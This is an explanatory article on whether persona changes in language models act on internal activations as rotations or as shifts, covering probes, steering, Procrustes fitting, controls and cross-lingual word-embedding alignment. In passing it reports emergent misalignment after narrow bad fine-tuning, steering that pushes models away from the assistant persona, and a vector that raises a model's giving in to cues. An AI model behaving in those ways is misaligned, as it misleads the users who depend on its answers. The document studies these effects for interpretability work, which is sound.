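# Are behavioral changes in language models rotations or translations of representations?

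## What would it mean for a persona change to be a rotation or a translation?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then train it to answer as one particular character, usually a helpful assistant. A model's persona is the character its answers express, including its traits and values. A user's instruction can change the persona, and so can further training, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

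Every persona change alters the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer. If we treat those numbers as points in a space of several thousand dimensions, the change moves the points. A translation moves every point the same distance in the same direction, while a rotation turns all the points together about the origin. Real persona changes may well be neither, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions, which can be tested.

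### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up in several of the experiments below, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. For a token with vector h, one layer makes two additions:

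h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token by itself, and Norm rescales the vector beforehand. An activation is the value of the stream for one token at one layer. Each layer adds to the stream, but this doesn't show that a persona change is a translation, because what a layer adds depends on h and so differs from one text to the next.

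Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran simple true and false statements, such as "The city of X is in Y", through LLaMA-2 models. They averaged the activations for each class and subtracted the false mean from the true mean. The resulting difference in means, θ = μ₊ − μ₋, points from "false" toward "true". Such a direction can serve as a probe, a simple classifier that classifies a statement as true if w·h + b is above zero, where w is the direction, h is the statement's activation, and b sets the threshold. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is another way to find w.

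Researchers compare the directions of two vectors, a and b, using cosine similarity, which is the dot product a·b divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Researchers also locate personas by averaging. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked each role 240 questions under five different instructions. They kept the answers that a judge model found sufficiently in character and averaged the activations over them to get vectors for the roles. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the role vectors. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily, which is good evidence that position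 along the axis matters. But an average gives only the center of a set of activations, so it can't show whether the set has also rotated around that center.

### Three ways to change a persona

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for adapting a model by whether they modify the input, the activations or the weights (the learned numbers that define the network).

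A prompt changes the input but not the weights, so any difference in the activations comes from the added text. A persona can also change without anyone explicitly asking for it. Lu and colleagues found that activations moved away from the assistant end of their axis in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in ones that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings.

Steering modifies the activations while the model runs, most often by adding a fixed steering vector at a chosen layer. The change at that layer is a translation by construction. The later layers are not linear, so a translation at layer 12 may no longer be one at layer 24.

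Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, can update all of a model's weights, or it can train far fewer parameters with the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction BA, so that an input x now produces W₀x + BAx. The added vector BAx depends on x. Even at rank one, the smallest possible correction, where the added vector always lies along the same line, its size and sign vary with the input. So low-rank training does not guarantee a constant shift, even at the matrix where it acts.

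### What each description predicts

If a persona change is a translation, it adds the same vector v to every activation h, so h becomes h + v. If it is a rotation, h becomes Rh, where the matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I and therefore preserves lengths and angles. Reflections also satisfy this condition, and most of the literature includes them. Translations and rotations are both special cases of an affine map, in which h becomes Ah + b and the matrix A may also stretch, shear or flatten the space.

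A translation adds the same vector v to every activation, so the difference between two activations stays the same: (h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂. A rotation R changes the difference to R(h₁ − h₂), which has the same length but in general a new direction. A concept direction is an average of such differences, so it also stays the same under a translation but generally turns under a rotation.

Suppose a linear probe trained before the change gives a representation h the score w·h + b. After a translation by v, the score becomes w·(h + v) + b = w·h + (b + w·v). Every score shifts by the same amount, w·v, so a new threshold repairs the probe. After a rotation R, the score becomes w·(Rh) + b, and replacing w with Rw restores the original scores.

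For example, suppose true statements sit at (3, 1) and false ones at (1, 1), and the probe classifies a statement as true when its first coordinate is above a threshold of 2. A translation by (5, 0) moves the points to (8, 1) and (6, 1). The probe now classifies both as true, but raising the threshold to 7 separates them again. If the original points are instead rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise about the origin, they move to (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). Their first coordinates are now equal, so no threshold on that coordinate can separate them.

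Real cases are rarely this extreme. In thousands of dimensions, a rotation can turn one plane and leave every direction perpendicular to it unchanged, so some probes would still work. How much any one probe degrades depends on the cosine between w and Rw.

Neither a translation nor a rotation of the whole space changes the angle between two concept directions, so a change in that angle means something else has happened. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. Under each instruction they built 33 semantic axes, each from ten pairs of opposed words. The cosine between the liberal–conservative axis and the good–bad axis was 0.39 under the liberal persona, −0.47 under the conservative persona, and near zero with no system prompt. The two personas' spaces remained very similar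 overall, so a translation or rotation might still approximate the change between them fairly well, but it cannot fully account for it.

### Four things that researchers call rotation

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from a single word.

"Rotation" most often refers to a difference in coordinates between models. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Two separately trained models may therefore hold much the same features in different coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. An autoencoder trained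 on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would have. After a single rotation, calculated from paired activations with a Procrustes fit, its explained variance came within 0.025 of its score on the original copy. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, extended the idea to models of different families. They fitted a rotation on a set of shared words and used it to transfer steering vectors for other words to a second language model. The transferred vectors had 92% of the steering effect achieved with the best unrestricted linear map. These results show how alike models are, but they do not describe a change of behavior. McCann's copies do the same job in different coordinates, so such a rotation cannot explain the difference between a kind persona and a cruel one.

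Taken literally, h → Rh describes a rigid rotation of the whole space. Within one model, a single R maps every activation from the old persona to the new one, so all concept directions rotate together. McCann reports that the rotation account also holds between checkpoints of a single training run. This is the closest result here to a rigid rotation within one model, but the run was ordinary training and involved no persona change. For prompted political personas, the changing cosines that Kozlowski and colleagues report are evidence against a rigid rotation.

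Other work uses "rotation" to mean that the direction of one concept turns. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed a model either to be honest or to lie about factual statements, and computed the true-minus-false direction at each layer in both conditions. Once true and false statements had separated, the two directions were roughly parallel. They then became perpendicular, and by the late layers they were nearly opposite. The same thing happened when the model was told to flatter a mistaken user. It also happened to the left–right direction when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint.

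Two translations can reverse a concept direction without rotating the whole space. Suppose every true statement's activation moves by one vector, v₊, and every false statement's by another, v₋. The concept direction d then becomes d + v₊ − v₋. If v₊ − v₋ equals −2d, the new direction is −d, and its cosine with the original is −1. Every direction at right angles to both shifts may still be unchanged.

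Fine-tuning can also turn a concept's direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as wrong medical advice. They trained one truth probe on the original model and another on the misaligned one. In three models, the cosine between the two probes was 0.35, 0.49 and 0.58, or roughly 70, 61 and 55 degrees. After fine-tuning a model to play historical figures, the cosine was 0.97, or about 14 degrees, but they measured it at a different layer, so the results are not strictly comparable. The probes also come from logistic regression, which Marks and Tegmark showed can tilt its direction to avoid interference from other features. Some of the turn could therefore reflect changes in those features.

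Finally, rotation can be something that an engineer does to a model. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, pick a plane that contains a behavior's direction, such as refusal, and turn activations within it. As *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the method, it rotates to a target angle. An activation 10 degrees short of the target turns by 10 degrees, and one 80 degrees short turns by 80. No single matrix R does that to all of them. (The word appears for weights as well: Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, use it for the principal axes of weight matrices, which turn during fine-tuning. That leaves open how the activations move.)

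Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. For example, two models can have the same persona even if their coordinates differ by a large rotation. A truth direction can reverse while the rest of the space doesn't change. Steering by angles might work well on a model whose persona changes are all translations.

### Why the answer matters

If a persona change is a translation, an engineer can measure the mean change v once, add it to the old model's activations to reproduce the new persona, and subtract it from the new model's activations to undo the change. If the change is a rotation R, the vector to add is Rh − h, which depends on the activation h, so a single vector can only be right on average.

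Adding a single vector can sometimes change a model's behavior substantially. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment with the mean difference in activations between a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and its base model, measured at one early layer on prompts without any cue toward an answer. Adding this vector to the base model raised the rate at which it gave in to such cues from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer, while a random vector of similar size barely changed the rate. This is strong evidence about one behavior but weaker evidence about geometry, since a shift may be enough to change an answer even if the activations have also rotated in ways that the answer does not reveal.

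The type of change also affects whether tools built on the old model still work. After a translation, steering vectors made from differences between activations still work unchanged, but probes need new thresholds. A rigid rotation could break all the tools, but the same matrix R would repair them all. If one concept's direction has turned, only the tools for that concept need replacing. Repair takes the most work when the angles among many concepts have changed, because no common correction exists and each tool needs its own check.

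This worry seems to apply to prompting as well as fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes for fine-tuned models but kept the original probe for prompted personas, because a prompt does not change the weights. The experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest that directions can change even when the weights do not. Kozlowski and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained classifiers for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applied them to controversial statements under the two political personas. The resulting ratings were politically slanted. A constant shift could not have favored one side's claims over the other's, because it would have changed every claim's rating by the same amount.

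## How can a rotation be told apart from a shift in real activations?

To test the two descriptions, researchers give the same prompts to a model before and after a change and record one activation per prompt each time, which gives a pair of points for each prompt. The best-fitting shift is simply the mean of the "after" points minus the mean of the "before" points, while finding the best-fitting rotation takes some linear algebra.

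### Finding the best rotation

Let X hold the activations before the change, one row per prompt, and let Y hold the activations after it, in the same order. With n prompts and d dimensions, both matrices are n × d. Because activations are now rows, a rotation multiplies them from the right, so XR takes the place of Rh. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the R that minimizes

‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

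The quantity ‖XR − Y‖² is the squared distance between each rotated point and its partner, added up over all prompts. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, credit the standard solution to Schönemann, who published it in 1966. It starts by expanding the square:

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖XR‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. R preserves lengths, so ‖XR‖² equals ‖X‖² for every R. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R maximizes tr(RᵀXᵀY).

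The next step is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which writes it as USVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal matrices, and S is zero except for the singular values s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal, none of them negative. A trace stays the same when the factors inside it move round in a cycle, so

tr(RᵀUSVᵀ) = s₁W₁₁ + s₂W₂₂ + … , where W = UᵀRV.

W is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of W is 1, which makes W the identity matrix. Solving UᵀRV = I gives

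R = UVᵀ.

This R may include a reflection. If it does, reversing the sign of the column of U for the smallest singular value makes R a proper rotation with the smallest loss of fit.

Fitting a shift as well takes one more step. Center both sets, calculate R from the centered points, and then map each x to (x − x̄)R + ȳ, where x̄ and ȳ are the two means. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, used this map to bring a model's activations for claims in seven languages closer to its activations for the same claims in English. (The same calculation has a longer history with word embeddings.)

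### A ladder of maps

A rotation's good fit is weak evidence unless it is compared with the fit of other maps. The natural choice is a series of maps ordered from the simplest to the most flexible.

| Map | Formula | Free numbers at 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | x | 0 |
| Shift | x + v | 4,096 |
| Rotation | xR | 8,386,560 |
| Rotation plus shift | xR + b | 8,390,656 |
| Full affine map | xA + b | 16,781,312 |

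The matrix R has d² entries, but the condition RᵀR = I leaves only d(d − 1)/2 of them free. A rotation still has about 2,000 times as many free parameters as a shift, so a fair comparison fits the maps on some prompts and measures their errors on others. If a shift does about as well as a rotation plus a shift, a rotation isn't needed to explain the data. If the full affine map does much better than both, the change probably stretches the space or alters the angles between concepts.

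Leaving one type of map out of the comparison can mislead. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fitted maps from steering vectors to the changes they caused later in the network. On held-out concepts, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with an affine map, 0.44 with scaling alone and 0.31 with a constant shift. The paper concludes that both rotation and translation contribute. But it did not fit a rotation by itself, so stretching could explain the affine map's better fit equally well.

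The comparison should also include a rotation with an overall scale factor. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) used fitted maps to carry numerical information between text and image versions of the same operation. A rotation recovered 0.718 of the intended effect on average, a rotation times one fitted scale recovered 0.914, and an unrestricted linear map recovered 0.963. Testing the rotation only without a scale factor would have made it seem a much worse description than it was.

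Ahmad and colleagues compared several transformations on 750 claims not used for fitting. They measured how well a model's own verdicts ranked true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over eight models and seven languages, the score rose from 0.820 for the unmodified models to 0.853 with a rotation plus a shift, but fell to 0.786 with an unconstrained linear map. The shift alone recovered 43% of the gain, and the rotation alone recovered 74%.

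The scores don't establish that the true relation between the languages is a rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so with unlimited data the unconstrained fit could match the pairs at least as closely. It failed here partly because 750 claims are too few to determine the matrix's millions of entries. The fitting method (ridge regression) also maps to zero any direction that the fitting claims don't cover, whereas a rotation keeps it. For two states of one model, a fairer version of this fit might pull the matrix toward the identity instead of toward zero.

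The choice of score matters too, because a rotation can predict activations less accurately than other maps and still better preserve which ones are close together. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between separate models that had each learned a single language. Affine maps and small neural networks predicted the target activations with less error than a rotation did, but they were worse at picking out a sentence's translation from among other sentences.

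### Why shifts and rotations look alike

A shift by (0, 2) moves the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) to (10, 3) and (10, 1). A counterclockwise rotation of 11.3 degrees about the origin moves them to about (9.61, 2.94) and (10.00, 0.98), which is nearly the same result. Even the wrong kind of map fits well. A single shift accounts for 99% of the squared movement that the rotation caused, and a single rotation about the origin accounts for 98% of the squared movement that the shift caused.

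Only the rotation changes the difference between the two points. This difference is (0, 2) at the start and still (0, 2) after the shift. After the rotation, it is about (−0.39, 1.96), which has the same length but is tilted by 11.3 degrees.

The trouble comes from the points' distance from the origin, which is large compared with their distance from each other. Write any activation as m + c, where m is the mean of all the activations and c is what is particular to one prompt. A rotation about the origin moves this activation by

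(Rm − m) + (Rc − c).

The first part is the same for every prompt, so it is a shift. If R turns m and c by similar angles, the sizes of the two parts are proportional to the lengths of m and c. When m is much longer, nearly all the movement is shared across prompts.

Real activations have a large common mean. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each type of token in two models, then found the center of those averages. The center's distance from the origin grew from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. In GPT-2, the averages' typical distance from the center was about 0.8 times the center's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times in the last. In Gemma-2, this ratio started above 1 and settled at 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper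 layers. If a rotation turned every vector by the same angle, a shift would account for roughly 60% of the squared movement at a ratio of 0.8 and over 90% at 0.3.

Centering removes the shared part, whatever caused it. In the example, the centered points are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shift leaves them in place, so a Procrustes fit on the centered points gives the identity, while the rotation tilts them and the fit gives 11.3 degrees. Centering can also change measured similarities greatly. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), it lowered the average cosine between cluster centers in the small model Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002.

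Rotating points about their own mean and rotating them about the origin differ only by a shift. Centering the activations can therefore change whether a change counts as "a rotation with no shift", but not whether it includes a rotation at all. The "rotation only" version that Ahmad and colleagues tested rotated activations about the non-English mean, so it kept that mean in place, whereas a rotation about the origin would generally have moved it.

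A few very large coordinates cause a related problem. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that these "massive activations" can dominate an activation's length while barely varying between inputs. They also distort angles. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in a base model with the same direction in models trained from it. In one model family, the cosine between these directions in raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave steadier results. But a rotation of rescaled coordinates is not generally a rotation of the original ones, so a ladder should use one scaling throughout.

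### When a good rotation exists

There is a way to check for a rotation without fitting one. A rotation preserves the dot product of every pair of activations, so the table of dot products before the change should match the table after it. (For a rotation plus a shift, the same holds once both sets are centered.)

Maystre and colleagues proved how far an approximate match can be trusted. If the dot products before and after differ by at most δ in root mean square, then some orthogonal map brings the points to within an average squared distance of

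√(2d) · δ.

They also constructed a case that reaches this bound, so no tighter bound of the same form is possible. Earlier bounds depended on the particular data and, with a fixed average error, loosened as the number of points grew. The new bound avoids both problems, but at the width of a language model it still requires a small δ. At 4,096 dimensions, √(2d) is about 90. Two unit vectors at right angles are a squared distance of 2 apart, so for activations of unit length the bound is informative only when δ is below about 0.02. Real data may align far better than this worst case.

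Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, proved a related result for models that place images and texts in one space. If two such models agree on the similarities between images and texts in a small set of anchor examples, a single orthogonal map must relate the two models. In an unusually strict held-out test, they fitted a map between two models using only images. After centering, the map also aligned the texts, even though images and texts occupy separate regions in each model. A persona study could similarly fit a map on prompts about one subject and test it on prompts about another.

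All of this assumes that lengths and angles are meaningful inside a model. Murphy and Brostow argue that they are, because of normalization. Without it, one could rewrite the residual stream in any invertible basis, including a stretched one, without changing the model's function, so the angles would be arbitrary. Normalization fixes the angles within each model, but it does not guarantee that a rotation relates two models, so that still has to be measured.

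### How a rotation can fit noise

Dot products can also match by accident. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles and have nearly equal lengths, so two unrelated random clouds have almost the same table of dot products. A rotation can therefore be fitted that carries one cloud almost exactly onto the other, but it won't work on new points from the same clouds. For n random points in d dimensions, with n much smaller than d, the squared error left after fitting is about n/(2d) of a point's squared length, or 2.4% for 200 points in 4,096 dimensions.

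Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) analyzed this bias in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. The orthogonal matrix overfits, so the usual calculation makes two representations look closer than they are. Halving the error takes about four times as many inputs. Under their bounds, if the number of dimensions doubles, keeping the same accuracy takes between two and four times as many inputs. They offer an estimator with less bias but more variance.

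Too few prompts also leave the rotation undetermined. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that fitting a rotation to 750 claims at 4,096 dimensions leaves about 5.6 million free parameters, and every choice of them fits the claims equally well. In their tests this hardly affected the output, because the fitting claims covered at least 98.3% of the squared length of a new activation. But the apparent size of the rotation becomes almost meaningless. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the standard solution for R was at a distance of 76.5 from the identity matrix, nearly the 78.4 expected of a random rotation. An equally good solution, chosen to be as close as possible to the identity, was at a distance of 38.7, and the two gave almost identical results on held-out claims.

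So a study that reports a large rotation needs to specify which of the many solutions it measured, and any claim that a rotation fits needs two controls. The first is to test the fit on held-out prompts. The second is to repeat the fit with shuffled pairs, matching each prompt's "before" activation with another prompt's "after" activation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses many such shuffles to estimate the score a similarity measure gives by chance. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, a similarity score that ignores rotations averaged 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 for shuffled ones. When Ahmad and colleagues shuffled their claims before fitting, the models' score fell to 0.621, far below the 0.820 of the untouched models.

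Shuffling the pairs cannot test for a shift, because the difference between two means does not depend on how the activations are paired, so the fitted shift v stays the same. Shuffling also preserves the common mean, so a rotation test that uses it needs centered activations. Otherwise, the common mean will make even the shuffled fit look good.

Fine-tuning also involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs with the same settings produce different models. The control is to fine-tune the model twice on the same neutral data, changing only the random seed, and to run the whole ladder on the resulting pair. Any rotation between those two models is noise, not an effect of persona. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation from training was about twice the error bar that papers usually quote. The noise was small in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs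 via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), which fine-tuned a Llama model on two datasets with three seeds each. Its measure of representational change differed by 0.38 between datasets but had standard deviations of only 0.013 and 0.024 between seeds.

When the claim is about one concept's direction, unrelated directions are a useful control. Tsatsos found that the safe-to-unsafe direction turned by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees when developers trained base models on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. But 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How", turned by comparable amounts, so the size of the turn is not evidence of a change specific to safety. A rotation of the whole space might produce this pattern, but so would many separate changes that pushed each direction a different way. The only way to distinguish these explanations is to test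 whether a single R works on held-out prompts.

### What happens when the prompts don't match

Even a perfect fitting procedure gives the wrong answer if the two models receive different inputs. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) examines this problem in comparisons between a base model and a version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers normally format the trained model's input with its chat template, which adds special markers where each turn begins and ends, but give the base model plain text. Subtracting the base model's activations from the trained model's then mixes the effect of training with the effect of the markers.

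Nakamura recorded activations at the last token of 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions, for three pairs of models. From these came four matrices, in which each column is the difference for one harmful request:

- The naive matrix subtracts the base model on plain text from the trained model with the template.
- The template-matched matrix uses the template for both models.
- The within-model matrix subtracts the trained model on plain text from the same model with the template, which isolates the effect of formatting.
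- The difference-in-differences matrix starts from the template-matched one and subtracts the average change on harmless questions.

The main measurement was effective rank, here the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the summed squares in a matrix. Nakamura reports it mostly as a share of the model's width, averaged over layers. Converted to approximate numbers of directions, the results are:

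| Model | Naive | Template-matched | Within-model | Difference-in-differences | Template-matched, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 54 | 41 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 60 | 43 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 40 | 59 | 80 |

Mismatched formatting inflated the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. A researcher using the naive matrix would have concluded that the changes from training were much more complicated than they were.

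Matching the template did not reveal what was specific to harmful requests. Nakamura compared each matrix's leading direction with the refusal direction, which is the trained model's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean on harmless ones. The cosine was between 0.18 and 0.39 for the naive and template-matched matrices, but for the difference-in-differences matrix it was 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma. Some of that improvement follows from the algebra, because the average column of the difference-in-differences matrix is exactly the trained model's refusal direction minus the corresponding direction in the base model. If the base model's direction is short, the average column has to be similar to the trained model's refusal direction.

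Several checks support the rank measurement. In a small network where Nakamura had deliberately added a one-direction change, the method found about one direction. When the prompts were repeatedly resampled, the count for a given layer varied by only about one or two either way. These counts tended to fall below the full-sample count (about 36 against 49 in one Qwen layer) because resampling leaves fewer distinct prompts. In one middle layer of Llama, the count was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, so it had nearly leveled off. Low rank is not unique to safety training. Differences between English and French, or between questions and statements, also needed few directions, though about two to three times as many as the safety change. Removing only the direction with the second-largest share of the variation in Llama had almost no effect on how often the model refused, so a direction's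 share of the variation doesn't show how much it matters for behavior.

Template matching has its own weakness, because a base model has not learned what the markers mean. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to the base version of a small Qwen3 model, the model produced gibberish. Part of the template-matched difference may therefore be the base model's reaction to unfamiliar input. Tsatsos instead gave every model plain text, which took the chat models outside their usual format. Reporting results for both formats seems safest. Many persona experiments avoid the problem because they fine-tune a model that has already learned the template.

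The last column of the table is the most direct evidence on shifts and rotations. Subtracting the average column from the template-matched matrix raised the effective rank from 12–17 to 76–80. Removing one direction can raise the rank this much only if that direction held most of the summed squares. In the layers Nakamura examined, one direction was also enough to reach a looser threshold of 80% of the summed squares in Llama and Gemma, and Qwen needed about 1.2 directions on average. Most of the change that training made on these requests was therefore a shift common to all of them. The harmless questions shared much of this shift too, which is why the template-matched matrix did not recover the refusal direction.

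A shared shift of this size could still come from a rotation, because rotating the activations about the origin also moves their large common mean. The remainder could come from a rotation in roughly 40 planes, from different shifts for different kinds of harmful request, or from changes particular to each prompt. The effective rank of 76–80 is not enough to tell which. That figure may also be too low, because 200 prompts give a centered matrix at most 199 independent directions, and Nakamura checked the effect of sample size only before centering. Identifying the source of the remainder would require a Procrustes fit to the centered pairs, scored on held-out prompts.

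## Why did rotations align word embeddings across languages, and where did they fail?

The best-known success of rotations is in matching words across languages. In the 2010s, researchers trained one set of word vectors on English text and another on Spanish text, with no link between the two, then found a rotation that brought most common English words next to their Spanish translations. Rotations worked only under certain conditions, and for some languages they worked far better once researchers had removed a shift. Given how closely a rotation can match two languages, it seems reasonable to guess that two personas might also differ by little more than a rotation.

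### From a dictionary to a rotation

These vectors are static word embeddings. Each word has one vector, which is the same in every sentence, whereas a language model's activation for a word depends on the surrounding text. A common way to train them is the skip-gram method, which gives every word an input vector v and an output vector u and adjusts both until words predict their neighbors well. The probability of finding word i near word j is

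P(i | j) = exp(uᵢ·vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·vⱼ),

where k runs over the whole vocabulary. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "school" and "university", end up with similar vectors.

Only dot products appear in this formula, so rotating all the vectors together changes no prediction. Two training runs therefore have no reason to end up with the same orientation. (Stretching the input vectors and squeezing the output vectors to match would also change no prediction, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that a rotation is enough.)

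Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the vectors for a few numbers and animals and saw similar arrangements in English and Spanish. Their explanation was that languages share concepts grounded in the same world, in which a cat is smaller than a dog. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, translated them with Google Translate, and looked for the matrix W that minimized

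Σ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is a word's vector and zᵢ is the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and picked the target word with the highest cosine similarity. On the next 1,000 words, the first choice was correct 33% of the time from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. A method based on similar spelling scored 13% and 5%. With several billion words of training text, the Spanish score rose to 53%. These figures are on the low side, because synonyms counted as errors.

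Mikolov and colleagues described the map as "a rotation and scaling", but their calculation did not require it to be one. Their best English-to-Spanish result on the smaller corpora used 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish ones. A linear map from 800 dimensions to 200 loses at least 600 dimensions, so it cannot be a rotation.

The rotation came two years later. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, noticed that the method used three different measures of closeness: dot products to train the vectors, squared distance to fit W, and cosine similarity to look up translations. For vectors of length 1 the three agree, since ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2(a·b) and a·b is the cosine. So they rescaled every vector to length 1 during training and required W to be orthogonal, which kept the mapped vectors at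 that length. They tested both methods on 6,000 English–Spanish word pairs, fitting on nine tenths and testing on the rest in turn:

| Dimensions (both languages) | Original vectors, any linear map | Unit-length vectors, orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30.4% | 39.0% |
| 500 | 25.8% | 39.9% |
| 700 | 20.7% | 41.0% |

The comparison changed both the vectors and the map, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rotation. But as the dimensions increased, the unrestricted map got worse and the orthogonal one got slightly better. At 700 dimensions, the unrestricted matrix has 490,000 entries to estimate from 5,400 word pairs, so overfitting seems a likely cause of its decline. The orthogonal constraint may have helped partly by preventing this, which could be true even if the two languages' embeddings don't differ by a rotation.

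### Alignment without a dictionary

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) gave more impressive evidence, because it found the rotation without any translated words. It used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia with fastText, a version of skip-gram that also uses parts of words. The method trained a discriminator network to tell English vectors mapped by W from real vectors of the other language, and trained W to make the two indistinguishable. After each update, a small correction moved W back toward an orthogonal matrix.

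This gave a rough alignment. Conneau and colleagues then built a dictionary from frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbors across the two languages, and used it to calculate a new W with a Procrustes fit. They also changed how they looked up translations, because in high-dimensional spaces a few "hub" words are close to many others and turn up as false translations. Their score, CSLS, penalizes hubs by taking twice the cosine between two words and subtracting each word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the other language.

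On 1,500 test words, this method translated 81.7% correctly from English to Spanish, while a Procrustes fit that used a real 5,000-word dictionary scored 81.4%. For German the scores were 74.0% and 73.5%. The dictionary mattered more for distant languages, raising the score from 44.0% to 51.7% for Russian and from 32.5% to 42.7% for Chinese.

The discriminator had no information about which words were translations, so it could compare only the overall shapes of the two clouds of points. A rotation can't change a cloud's shape. If rotating one cloud onto the other matches words with their translations, the clouds must already have had nearly the same shape. This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a rotation fitted to known translation pairs.

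But the shape depended heavily on the training text. With a dictionary, the English-to-Italian score was 44.9% for older vectors trained on web pages and 63.7% for fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues attributed only about two points of this gain to fastText itself. They attributed most of the rest to the training text, because words probably occur together in similar ways in Wikipedia's different language editions.

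### Testing the isomorphism assumption

Researchers call the underlying idea the isomorphism assumption: the words of two languages have nearly the same arrangement in their two spaces, so a rotation can map one onto the other. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, proposed a way to measure how far it holds:

1. In each language, link every word to its nearest neighbors to form a graph.
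2. Compute the graph's Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A records which words share a link, and the diagonal matrix D records how many links each word has.
3. Find the eigenvalues of both Laplacians, and keep the k largest from each, with k just large enough to cover 90% of the total in one of the two graphs.
4. Add up the squared differences, Δ = Σ (λᵢ − λ′ᵢ)².

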